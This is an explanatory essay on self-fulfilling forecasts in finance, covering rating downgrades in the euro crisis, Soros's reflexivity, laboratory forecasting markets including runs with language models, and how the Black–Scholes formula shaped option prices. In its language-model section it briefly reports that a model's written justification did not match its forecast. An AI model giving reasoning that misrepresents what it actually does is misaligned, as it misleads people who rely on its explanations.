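Many politicians blamed the rating agencies. The European Commission threatened to ban them from publishing country ratings in critical situations, as Url reports in *Rating Agencies* (2012). A downgrade can frighten investors and so raise a government's borrowing costs, apart from any effect of the ECB's collateral thresholds.

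Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, looked for downgrades that economic facts did not justify. They estimated how Fitch's ratings of 26 developed countries normally depended on income, debt, inflation and other figures. In 2009 and 2010, Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain were rated about 2.3 notches lower than these figures implied. Each notch of this gap was associated with a spread about 1.35 percentage points higher. The whole gap would therefore account for roughly 3 points, enough to seriously harm a heavily indebted country.

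The estimate rests on only eight year-end ratings, from four countries over two years. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, the markdown shrank to 1.3 notches. They also acknowledge that their formula may not match the agency's actual method. Fitch's analysts may have seen trouble that the figures didn't yet show, and Greece did impose large losses on its bondholders in 2012.

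It is also unclear whether ratings moved yields or followed them. In weekly data, Gärtner and colleagues found results consistent with ratings leading spreads in all four countries, and no sign of spreads leading ratings in two of them. But if an agency reacts to bad news a week before most investors do, its downgrade will precede the rise in yields without causing it.

Url studied four countries on the edge of the euro area from 1994 to 2011 and found no evidence of a vicious circle of downgrades, rising interest rates and growing debt. Changes in investors' appetite for risk explained more than half of the variation in spreads. Panic could still have been a cause of the crisis, but these results suggest that investors could panic without much influence from the rating agencies.

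The largest round of downgrades shows why it is hard to measure their effect with event studies. On January 13, 2012, S&P downgraded nine euro-area countries, cutting Italy and Spain by two notches each, yet Italy's ten-year yield fell over the following month. S&P had warned of the cuts in December, so prices probably already reflected them. The ECB's three-year loans were also helping banks buy government bonds at the time, which could easily have hidden any effect of the downgrades.

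### What Italy's choice of bonds suggests

Bocola and Dovis looked for signs of panic among lenders in how the government borrowed. If a government fears that lenders will suddenly refuse to roll over its debt, it should sell longer bonds, so that less falls due at once. If its problem is a weak economy, their model predicts that it will sell shorter bonds. Lenders charge less for these because a government that must soon borrow again has a stronger reason to keep its finances in order.

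The average maturity of Italy's debt fell by about 0.2 years in 2011, whereas a crisis driven by fear that investors would refuse to lend should have lengthened it by about 0.5 years. Investors were demanding more compensation for holding long bonds at the time, which could also have led Italy to borrow for shorter periods, but Bocola and Dovis found that this was not enough to explain the change. They estimate that the risk of investors refusing to lend accounted for an average of 13% of the spread in their model between early 2008 and mid-2012.

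The share is larger than that average at the end of the period. In the second quarter of 2012, the model produces a spread of 2.5 percentage points. Economic conditions explain 1.75 points, and the risk of a refusal accounts for the other 0.75, or 30% of the spread.

The model also fails to reproduce the sharp jump in Italy's spread in the second half of 2011, and attributes much of it to measurement error. When Bocola and Dovis left out the data on maturity, the model followed the jump more closely, and most of the improvement came from the fear that lenders would refuse to lend. Their low estimate therefore depends on how well Italy's choice of bond maturities reflects what its officials feared. Officials who expected the panic to pass might have borrowed short-term to avoid locking in high rates for ten years, but the model would attribute that choice to a weak economy.

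Their estimate also leaves out Calvo's mechanism, in which high interest rates themselves make default more likely. Ayres and colleagues studied that mechanism and found only a limited role for it in Spain. In their model, the Spanish government avoids high rates by borrowing less, whereas Spain's actual spread exceeded 5 percentage points. When they made lenders more pessimistic and changed nothing else, the model produced high spreads and frequent defaults. They kept pessimism constant over time, but suggest that changes in it might explain what happened in 2012.

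### Why the fall in yields fits both explanations

Credit Writedowns' *Panic-driven austerity in the Eurozone and its implications* (2013) describes the ECB's promise as an experiment that could show whether fear or economic facts had driven spreads. Italy's spread narrowed while its economy continued to weaken, so economic facts can't explain the narrowing. But the promise could have lowered yields even if the earlier fears were reasonable.

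In the example, a state that borrows 104 has to pay 13.75% whatever lenders expect, because it can't repay in a recession even at 3%. Suppose the central bank promises to buy its bonds at a yield of 4%. Lenders then accept 4%, because they know they can sell to the central bank. The yield falls about as much as it would for the state that borrows 100, but the state that borrows 104 will still default in a recession. Anyone who lends it 104 at 4% and holds the bonds to maturity will get back only about 99 on average, so the central bank has taken on an expected loss of about 5.

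The fact that the ECB never bought any bonds doesn't show which case applied, because investors who count on a rescue will hold the bonds as long as nothing tests the promise. The fact that Spain and Italy have kept paying doesn't show it either, because a government with a 20% risk of default usually pays.

Bocola and Dovis tried to separate the explanations by calculating how Italy's spread would have changed if the promise had removed only the risk that lenders would refuse to roll over the debt. The table compares the calculated changes with the actual changes since the second quarter of 2012, in percentage points.

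| Quarter | Actual change in the spread | Change if the promise had only removed the risk of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2012 | −0.88 | −1.69 |
| First quarter of 2013 | −1.37 | −1.10 |
| Second quarter of 2013 | −2.15 | +0.60 |

The predicted spread drops at once and then climbs as the Italian economy worsens, but the actual spread kept falling. Bocola and Dovis take this as evidence that investors expected the ECB to rescue Italy if necessary. But the ECB's promise may also have removed fears that their model leaves out, including the fear that Italy would leave the euro. The model missed much of the jump in 2011, so it could be expected to miss part of the fall too.

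In July 2022 the ECB added the Transmission Protection Instrument, which allows it to buy a country's bonds if their yields rise further than the country's economic conditions justify. The country doesn't need to be in a rescue programme, but its debts must be sustainable and it must broadly follow the European Union's budget rules. The ECB did not use the instrument when French spreads widened after President Macron called a surprise election in June 2024. To use it, the ECB would have to judge how much of a rise in yields was unjustified, and De Grauwe and Ji still disagree with Bocola and Dovis about how much was unjustified in 2011.

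## Reflexivity: Soros's theory and laboratory markets where forecasts set the price

In the euro-area crisis, investors who feared a default pushed up borrowing costs, which made a default more likely. The hedge fund manager George Soros thinks such loops are normal in financial markets. He set out his theory, reflexivity, in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014), an essay for a journal symposium on his ideas. Economists have tested part of the theory in laboratory markets where participants' own forecasts set the price.

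### Beliefs that change the facts

Soros argues that investors try both to understand the world, which he calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. The two can interfere with each other. For example, whether a bank will survive depends partly on what its depositors believe, so the facts are not an independent check on those beliefs, as they are on a belief about whether it is raining.

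Soros adds that investors' overall view of a market is always partly wrong. A mistaken view can therefore change the facts, and the changed facts can seem to confirm it. He complains that behavioural economics, the study of people's systematic errors, explains why a price may be wrong but ignores how a wrong price affects the company. EntreMed, for example, could raise more money for its trials because its share price was high.

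In Soros's account, a boom needs a real trend and a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a building doesn't depend on how freely banks lend. Cheap loans raise property prices, so borrowers default less often and banks relax their standards further. When lending shrinks, borrowers have to sell, so the bust is faster than the boom.

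### How a high share price can raise earnings

Soros's best-known example is the mortgage trust, a company that raises money from shareholders and lends it to property developers. American law required these trusts to pay out most of their profits, so they grew mainly by borrowing and selling new shares.

Suppose a trust has 1 million shares and $10 million of capital, on which it earns 12% a year. Investors pay $20 a share, twice its book value (capital per share). The trust then sells another million shares at that price.

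| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1 million | 2 million |
| Capital | $10 million | $30 million |
| Book value per share | $10 | $15 |
| Yearly earnings per share | $1.20 | $1.80 |

Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although the trust is no better at lending than before. The gain comes from the new shareholders, who paid $20 for shares with $15 of capital behind them. Somebody who looks only at earnings growth may conclude that the trust deserved its high price. If investors go on paying 16.7 times earnings, the price rises to $30. The trust can then double its share count again, which lifts earnings to $2.70 a share.

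The equation for price forecasts can't describe this, because it treats V, the price without the forecast, as fixed. Here the high price has raised the value of a share. But the process depends on buyers willing to pay more than book value. Once the price falls to book value, selling new shares adds nothing to earnings per share, and investors who paid for growth have a reason to sell.

### Soros's report of 1970

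Soros analysed these trusts in an investment report in 1970. He argued that analysts could not forecast a trust's earnings first and its share price afterwards, because the earnings depended on the price. He predicted a self-reinforcing boom followed by a shakeout in which many trusts would fail. Since he expected the shakeout to be years away, he recommended the shares.

According to *The Alchemy of Finance*, the report moved prices, and the few existing trusts nearly doubled within about a month. New trusts then rushed to sell shares, and prices dropped almost as fast as they had risen. Soros already owned shares in the trusts and sold some during the surge. A slower, longer boom followed, and in the mid-1970s the trusts crashed, costing investors billions of dollars. Soros had reread his report by then and profited again by short selling.

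The report itself seems to have pushed the shares up quickly, before the effect reversed. However, the only evidence is the recollection of Soros, who made money from the episode, and other news may have helped the shares. His long-range prediction is more impressive, because a report from 1970 is unlikely to have caused failures several years later. Scoring the forecast after one month would have mainly rewarded him for the early price move, which showed less foresight than the long-range prediction.

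### Is the theory testable, and is it new?

Soros says that other forces can cut a boom short at any time, and he gives no method for dating the turning point. His theory therefore fits both booms that end in a crash and booms that fade early. He concedes that reflexivity is not scientific by the standard of his teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could prove false. He thinks the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect the available information, also fails that standard.

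Soros offers his profits as a substitute for a scientific test of his theory. He treats each investment as a hypothesis and drops it if he decides that he is wrong rather than the market. His profits show that he was a good investor, but a trader can succeed for reasons that have little to do with his theory. If other investors copy Soros, some of his profits may come from their orders.

Another objection is that economists already knew this. The New York Review of Books noted in 2008 that the Victorian economists John Stuart Mill and Alfred Marshall would have recognised Soros's cycles of boom and bust. Soros himself credits earlier writers, including Merton, and accepts that he is partly stating the obvious, but replies that modern economics left it out. Beinhocker (2013) agreed with him in the symposium, arguing that for about 140 years economists had described the economy as a machine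 and people as detached analysts of it.

Calvo's model of government debt, published a year after Soros's book, has this kind of loop, so that reply goes too far. The disagreement is about whether people's beliefs are correct. Lenders in Calvo's example who expect a 20% risk of default are right. Economists call such beliefs rational expectations, a concept that John Muth introduced in 1961. Soros thinks investors are usually wrong, often in the same direction.

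The symposium brought together 18 scholars, according to INET Oxford, a research institute. Some tried to make Soros's ideas usable. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) proposes mathematical models that researchers can compare with data, even though the models allow for errors nobody can assign a probability to. Soros had wanted social science to have its own methods, but after reading Beinhocker he conceded that the separation could do more harm than good in the long run.

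The most direct test came from the Amsterdam economist Cars Hommes, who contrasted Soros's view with Muth's in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria* (2013). Muth had argued that individual mistakes matter little as long as they aren't strongly correlated, because they cancel out. Laboratory experiments can measure whether the mistakes do cancel out.

### A market with nothing but forecasts

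In Hommes's learning-to-forecast experiments, six people sit at separate computers and act as advisers to pension funds. In each of 50 periods, they forecast the next period's price of an asset, and a computer trades for the funds on the basis of their forecasts. They see past prices but not one another's forecasts. In the simplest version, the current price is

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

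The 3 is the average dividend per period, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The fundamental value, the price justified by the dividends alone, is 3 / 0.05, or 60. Participants know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate this value, but they don't know the equation.

If the average forecast is 80, the price is 83 / 1.05, or 79.05. The forecasts are almost self-fulfilling because λ is 0.95 in the equation for price forecasts. A steady forecast of 60 would be exactly right, but almost any other steady forecast would be nearly right.

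The researchers pay participants only for accuracy. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the reward falls with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. If all six participants forecast 80 in every period, a third above the asset's true value of 60, they miss the price by 0.95 and earn 1,276 points each, or 98% of the maximum. If one of them forecasts 60 instead, the price is 75.87. That participant earns nothing, while the other five still earn about 848 points each.

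### Bubbles with and without robot traders

The first of these experiments, published in 2005, also included computerised traders that always predicted 60. Their share of the market grew as the price moved away from that value, from about 10% at a price of 80 to 50% at a price of 200. These shares lower λ to 0.86 and 0.47 respectively, which makes large errors harder to sustain.

Prices in some groups moved slowly towards 60. In others they swung above and below it, and the swings either stayed steady or shrank. The participants' forecasts began far apart but moved close together within three to five periods, although the participants could not communicate. Their forecast errors were therefore strongly correlated, contrary to the condition in Muth's argument.

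*Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008) reports an experiment without the robots. Very large bubbles appeared in five of the six groups, and in one the price rose above 900, more than 15 times the fundamental value. The software rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants learned this only when they tried to enter one. Prices crashed after getting close to that limit.

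The participants were mostly chasing trends. One rule Hommes uses to describe them adds 1.3 times the latest price change to the last price. If the price has just gone from 70 to 80, the rule gives a forecast of 93. When everybody uses it, the next price is 91.4 and the one after that is 104.1. The forecast of 93 was for the second of these prices, so it was 11 too low and earned nothing. Participants would naturally correct the error by forecasting still higher, which pushes the price up further.

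Some bubbles are compatible with rational expectations. At a price of 80, a forecast of 81 would be exactly right if everybody then expected 82.05, and so on, with the gap above 60 growing by 5% each period. But in a later analysis, *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that four of the five bubbles grew significantly faster than that. They also calculated that the bubbles took an average of about 16 periods to form and only about three to lose half their peak value. This matches Soros's description of slow booms and fast busts, but not his explanation, since nobody in the laboratory had borrowed money or was forced to sell.

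### When forecasts push the price the other way

To test whether the participants had simply been bad at forecasting, *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009) changed only the direction in which forecasts moved the price. An earlier working paper by the same authors, *Forming price expectations in positive and negative feedback systems* (2004), described an experiment with this comparison, in which 78 people took part in 13 markets of six.

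In markets with positive feedback, higher forecasts raised the price, as they do for shares. In markets with negative feedback they lowered it, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more. Apart from small random shocks, the equations were

positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

In both markets, participants forecast the price for the same period that their forecasts affected, and 60 was the only fixed point. λ was 0.95 in the positive-feedback market and −0.95 in the negative-feedback market. An average forecast of 80 led to a price of 79.05 in the first and 40.95 in the second.

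| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time for forecasts to agree | 2 to 3 periods | about 10 periods |
| Price | kept swinging around 60 | close to 60 within 5 to 6 periods |

People agreed on a price much sooner when that price was wrong. If everyone forecasts 80 under negative feedback, they miss by 39 and earn nothing, so the error is obvious, but under positive feedback they miss by less than 1. The comparison is strong evidence that the feedback, rather than a lack of ability, kept prices wrong. It also suggests that Muth and Soros were each right about a different kind of market, since Muth's examples came from farming.

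### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have recently repeated both experiments with language models in place of people. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) used the 2009 markets, with six copies of one OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in each. The instructions closely followed those for people, and the models had to give their reasoning before each forecast.

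With negative feedback, GPT-4 settled at 60 after 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 after about 25, compared with about 10 for people. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. Like people, both models followed trends only when the feedback was positive. But when GPT-4 could see only its latest answer instead of the last three, it failed to settle in either kind of market.

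Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the harder 2008 market, using the same price equation and reward. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows some results for markets with six copies of one model.

| Forecasters | Markets run | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2008 | 6 | 83% | 240% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 617% |
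| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 100% | 325% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 40% | 212% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 142% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the 15 models never produced a bubble. Three of them, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast the fundamental value of 60 or very close to it. Most of the others made biased forecasts but didn't extrapolate trends aggressively enough to cause a bubble. Bubbles came mainly from models between these two groups, which could project an accelerating trend but didn't calculate the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so better reasoning can make a market less stable until a model reasons well enough to calculate the fundamental value.

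A market with several kinds of model was much harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own, and ran the market 50 times. A bubble formed in about half of the runs. In 12% of them, it came after a fairly calm first half of 25 periods.

When a model that had forecast 60 among copies of itself instead joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began at 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash then earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Compared with markets of six copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles were shorter and sharper with Gemini-3-Flash and slower to form with GPT-5 Mini. A model can therefore make prices less stable even when its only goal is to forecast them accurately.

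Saxena and colleagues attribute Gemini-3-Flash's success to predicting what the other forecasters would do. They base this on its written justifications, but models' justifications aren't always reliable. In the 2025 experiment, a copy of GPT-3.5 wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but cut its forecast by 2.5, and the cut helped end a bubble. Gemini-3-Flash also had the advantage of recognising the experiment, evidently from its training data, and it sometimes mentioned the price equation, which its instructions did not include. No model showed any knowledge of how high the original bubbles had gone, and Saxena and colleagues doubt that memory explains their main results.

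### What the laboratory leaves out

The fundamental value in the 2008 market is 60 even when the price is 900. A mortgage trust trading at 15 times its book value could sell shares and become more valuable, but the laboratory asset pays the same dividend regardless of its price. The experiments therefore test how beliefs and prices influence each other, but omit the effect of prices on companies, which Soros considers his main addition to economics.

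The researchers also chose the strength of the feedback. λ is 0.95 because they set the interest rate at 5% and included no other traders, so it isn't an estimate for any real share. Each participant controls only a sixth of the average forecast, and nobody publishes a forecast for the others to read. A trusted public forecast might have ended the bubbles if it were 60, or started them sooner if it were 500.

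In one later experiment, prices strayed further from the fundamental value when participants chose how much to buy or sell than when they only made forecasts. Real investors also choose how much to trade, but they risk their own money, which might make them more careful. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had language models both trade and forecast. Later experiments with up to about 100 people also produced bubbles, so group size doesn't seem to explain them.

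Hommes describes a search for the same behaviour outside the laboratory, using a model fitted to the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2012. In the model, fundamentalists expect the gap between price and value to shrink by about 5% a quarter, trend followers expect it to grow by 3.5%, and investors switch to whichever approach has recently been more profitable. Trend followers account for much of the model's explanation of the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s. Laboratory researchers know that the fundamental value is 60, but the model has to assume one for the S&P 500, and it uses a constant multiple of dividends. If investors had good reason to expect faster growth in the late 1990s, the model would count part of a justified rise as a bubble.

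## The Black–Scholes option formula: a pricing model that changed option prices

Participants in Hommes's laboratory markets could have calculated what the asset was worth. This is possible for few real assets, but in 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the value of a share option. Traders started using it that year, and by the late 1970s option prices were close to the values it gave. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that this was partly because traders were using the formula.

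### What an option is worth

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a set date. If the strike price is $100 and the share trades at $115 on that date, the option is worth $15. The option is worth nothing if the share trades below $100.

Black and Scholes showed how to price an option without predicting whether the share would rise. They had help from the economist Robert C. Merton, whose father, a sociologist, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Suppose a $100 share will be worth either $110 or $90 in six months, and ignore interest. A call with a strike price of $100 will pay $10 or nothing. An investor can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $5 of her own money and a $45 loan. The half share will be worth $55 or $45, which leaves $10 or nothing after she repays the loan. The option should therefore cost $5 too,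 however likely the share is to rise. If it cost $6, a trader could sell it, put $5 towards the half share and keep $1 without risk, a trade economists call arbitrage.

Real share prices move all the time, so the investor has to keep adjusting her mix of shares and borrowing. If she can do so continuously, the price of the call is

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

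d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the strike price, r the riskless interest rate, T the time left in years, and σ the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates over a year. N(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x.

For a share price and strike price of $100, six months to expiry, 5% interest and 20% volatility, d₁ is 0.247 and d₂ is 0.106. The formula gives an option price of $59.77 − $52.88, or $6.89. The $59.77 buys about 0.6 of a share, and the $52.88 is the loan.

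The derivation assumes that share prices follow a random walk with constant volatility and no sudden jumps. It also assumes that trading is free, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate to buy shares, and that short selling carries no penalty. Markets in 1973 did not meet these last three conditions, as MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and its Worlds*. Brokers charged high commissions, US rules banned investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and people who lent shares to short sellers kept the sale proceeds as collateral.

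### Black's price sheets

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted to options, opened on April 26, 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening. MacKenzie and Bamford report in *Counterperformativity* that call options that day cost 30% to 40% more than the model's prices, and that Gladstein phoned Scholes to complain that the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked their work and told him it was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options.

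The market may have been less wrong than he thought. Volatility is the one input that nobody can look up, because it depends on how much the share price will fluctuate in future. In the example, raising volatility from 20% to 30% lifts the option's price from $6.89 to $9.63, a 40% increase. Traders who expected 30% volatility would have considered the higher price fair.

Black sold traders printed sheets of theoretical prices, and some traders quoted prices straight from them. Buying options priced below the sheet's values and selling those priced above them pushes market prices towards those values. Black also taught his subscribers a way to trade that depended less on getting the volatility right. They could run the formula backwards to find an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that would justify its market price. All options on a share should have the same implied volatility,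 because volatility is a property of the share.

Suppose the six-month call with a strike price of $100 trades at $7.44, and another with a strike price of $110 trades at $2.40. Their implied volatilities are 22% and 18%. A trader who sells the first and buys the second is spreading. If enough traders do this, the prices move towards $6.89 and $2.91, where both options have an implied volatility of 20%.

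The formula also made options more respectable. Regulators had long associated them with gambling, and one compared them to marijuana and thalidomide. The exchange's founders had won approval without the formula, since the economists they hired in 1969 to argue for it did not use Black and Scholes's unfinished work. But the exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, later credited the formula with ending the talk of gambling and enabling the exchange to thrive. This is one participant's recollection, and MacKenzie and Bamford acknowledge that the effect is hard to document.

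The formula's effect on the borrowing rules is clearer. Option dealers gained permission to hedge entirely with borrowed money, as long as they held close to the number of shares the formula prescribed. The formula assumes that traders can borrow freely, and its use in the rules made that assumption more realistic.

### Prices move towards the formula

Black and Scholes had tested their formula on the small New York options market, using a broker's diaries. The fit was only rough, and sellers generally got favourable prices. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early prices in Chicago were even further from the formula.

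The formula's fit to market prices soon improved. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, describes his test of the formula on 1976–1978 prices of options on 30 large companies' shares. He took pairs of options that differed only in their strike price and looked for the single volatility that best matched both prices. Even at that volatility, the formula had to misprice at least one of the two options, but only by about 2%. He considered this good enough for a working guide, though not for professional dealers.

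This was strong evidence that the formula described the market well. But the test measures whether options on the same share have the same implied volatility, and spreading removes those differences. MacKenzie and Bamford therefore suspect that traders who used the formula helped it pass. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) conclude more broadly that the theory succeeded because traders used it to guide arbitrage and because markets came to fit its assumptions.

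MacKenzie distinguishes four ways in which an economic model can be performative:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the market use the model | A trader buys Black's sheets |
| Effective | Using it changes what happens in the market | Dealers sell more options because they know how to hedge them |
| Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes | Using it makes the market more like the model | Spreading brings implied volatilities together |
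| Counterperformative | Using it makes the market less like the model | Hedging causes price jumps that the model rules out |

Barnesian performativity resembles a self-fulfilling forecast, except that nobody has to believe the model. A trader who follows a printed sheet or a computer program affects prices the same way whether or not she trusts the underlying mathematics.

MacKenzie doesn't think that just any formula could have made itself true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the formula's prices, and everybody had used it, the option in the example would have sold for $13.78, although a trader could produce the same payoff for about $6.89. Buyers would have kept losing money, and sellers could have earned the difference until the price fell. In the equation for price forecasts, λ might have been close to 1 on the first day, but it could not have stayed there.

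### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so it protects an investor if the price falls. Puts are expensive, and in 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that large investors could use the Black–Scholes method to imitate puts instead of buying them. This strategy became known as portfolio insurance.

The method requires investors to sell as prices fall. Suppose a fund owns 100 shares priced at $100 and wants the protection of six-month puts with a strike price of $100. With the interest rate and volatility from the earlier example, it should keep about 60 shares and sell the rest. If the price suddenly drops to $90, it should keep only 31, so it has to sell another 29.

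One fund can do this without moving the market much, as the formula assumes. If many funds do it together, their sales push prices down further, and each fund has to sell more. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for how quickly the required hedge changes. Soros describes this kind of self-reinforcing fall, but traders can get caught in one simply by following a hedging rule.

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. The S&P 500 lost about 20%, and the futures contracts most used by portfolio insurers fell 29%. If prices followed the random walk that the formula assumes, the probability of a 29% fall would be about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The futures trader at Leland's firm told his bosses that trying to make all the sales the method required would drive the price to zero.

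Nobody has established how much portfolio insurers contributed to the crash. Investors already expected a correction after a long boom, and insurers were not the only sellers. MacKenzie and Bamford call the crash counterperformative only to the extent that the insurers' sales made it worse.

Its effect on option prices is easier to measure. The table shows the results of Rubinstein's test for options on the S&P 500. Each pair consisted of two calls, one with a strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above it.

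| Year | Smallest error the formula had to make |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 (to August) | 15.3% |

In 1986, implied volatility fell only from about 18.5% at the low strike price to 17% at the high one. By 1992, the drop was from 19% to 12.5%. Traders call this slope the volatility skew. It means that protection against a large fall had become much more expensive than the formula implied, which Rubinstein attributes to "crash-o-phobia". The skew was still there in January 1994, when *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* plotted it, and it has lasted.

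Fear of another crash explains why the error jumped in 1988, but it doesn't as easily explain why the error doubled again by 1992, because prices should have quickly reflected what investors learned from a one-day crash. Perhaps more investors wanted to buy puts after seeing portfolio insurance fail, or perhaps dealers took several years to replace the formula. Rubinstein also mentions that the formula may have been right and the market wrong, but he didn't test this, because it would mean traders could have made large profits by selling the overpriced options.

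Credit ratings are a clearer case of a model that undermined itself. Before the 2008 crisis, rating agencies let banks download their models for rating mortgage bonds and CDOs. Banks could search for the highest-yielding mix of loans that would still get a top rating, which was usually the riskiest mix. In MacKenzie and Bamford's comparison, subprime mortgage bonds defaulted at around a hundred times the rates assumed in S&P's 2006 model. The assumptions were reasonable given past defaults, but banks used them to build securities far riskier than those of the past.

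### Did traders need the formula?

The formula deserves less credit for changing option prices if traders had always priced options in roughly this way. *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes* (Moore and Juh, 2006) studied warrants, a form of call option, that traded in Johannesburg between 1909 and 1922, and found that investors had an intuitive grasp of how to price them long before the theory existed. *Commodity option pricing efficiency before Black, Scholes, and Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about commodity options between the world wars. An earlier version of the paper reports that these options were no more mispriced than modern ones and that their prices reacted just as much to changes in volatility.

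These studies show that option prices can come close to the formula's values without anyone using it, but not that this happened in Chicago, where prices started far from those values and approached them within a few years.

Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, makes a more useful comparison because he separates the overall level of option prices from how they vary with the strike price. Since the nineteenth century, the level has come much closer to what models imply. But prices then already had a volatility skew like today's, and Mixon concludes that modern models and exchanges have not fundamentally changed how traders price options.

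The fall in the overall level of option prices may have had little to do with the formula. Before 1973, brokers sold options individually, often to members of the public who had no easy way to compare prices. The Chicago exchange standardised the contracts and let professionals compete to buy and sell them. Competition and cheaper trading could have lowered prices without a formula. The exchange opened in the same year that Black and Scholes published, so nobody can fully separate the two causes.

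The skew is better evidence for MacKenzie. If it existed in the nineteenth century and has existed since 1987, the nearly equal implied volatilities of the years in between are the exception, and those are the years when traders followed the formula most directly. Cheaper trading can't easily explain the missing skew, because it helps traders remove price differences that offer a riskless profit, and a skew offers one only if volatility is constant. Traders had to believe that volatility was constant, or at least follow price sheets that assumed it. The comparison is imperfect because the data before and after 1987 come partly from different kinds of options.

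The formula fit option prices less well after 1987, even though its assumptions about borrowing and trading costs have become more realistic since 1973. This counts against another explanation MacKenzie considers, that the formula was simply the right way to price options and traders gradually learned it. A defender could reply that the formula was right about everything except crashes. If so, traders were underpricing protection against crashes before 1987, and their shared use of the formula is a plausible reason they all made the same mistake.

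A more radical objection is that traders never used the formula. Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, argue that traders already knew such a formula, and that Black, Scholes and Merton only found an argument that made it acceptable to economists. In their account, traders have relied since at least 1902 on rules of thumb and on put–call parity. Under put–call parity, a call plus enough cash to pay the strike price is worth the same as a put plus the share, because both end up worth the share price or the strike price, whichever is higher. They also point out that traders enter a different volatility for each strike price, which contradicts the theory.

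They are right that the formula had close predecessors. According to MacKenzie, the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked on a very similar equation and was already making money from hedged options. But "never" is hard to accept given Gladstein's contract and the traders who quoted prices from Black's sheets. Haug and Taleb's account fits the period since 1987 better, and MacKenzie agrees that few traders now use the original formula as a direct guide. It survives partly because traders still quote and compare options by their implied volatility. In *Science in Finance IX*, a reply to critics including Haug and Taleb, Wilmott defends the model as remarkably robust even when its assumptions fail.

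### Return patterns that shrink after publication

Academic research can also make a market behave less as the research describes. Researchers have published many patterns in share returns, such as one type of share tending to outperform another. If investors trade on such a pattern, it should weaken. MacKenzie notes that this often seems to have happened, and CFA Institute's *Do Economists Make Markets?* treats funds that eliminate the patterns they exploit as an example of performativity.

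McLean and Pontiff measured the effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 published patterns. Compared with the original data, the average return from trading on a pattern was 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop can't come from readers of the published article, so it is an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern from the research.

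Jacobs and Müller challenged how general this is in *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020). They tracked 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Professional investors may concentrate on American shares because those shares are cheaper to trade. If so, the original explanation could still hold there. But if publication alone removed patterns, the patterns should have faded in other rich countries too.

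Publishing such research can make its forecast look right at first and wrong later, because readers who act on it push up the price. Suppose a study shows that one type of share returns 12% a year while similar shares return 8%. A share of the first type costs $100, so investors expect it to be worth $112 in a year. If readers of the study push the price up to $102, anyone who already owned the share gains 2% within days. But a buyer at $102 can expect only 9.8% over the year, which cuts the advantage over similar shares from 4 percentage points to 1.8.

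### A trader that allows for its own influence

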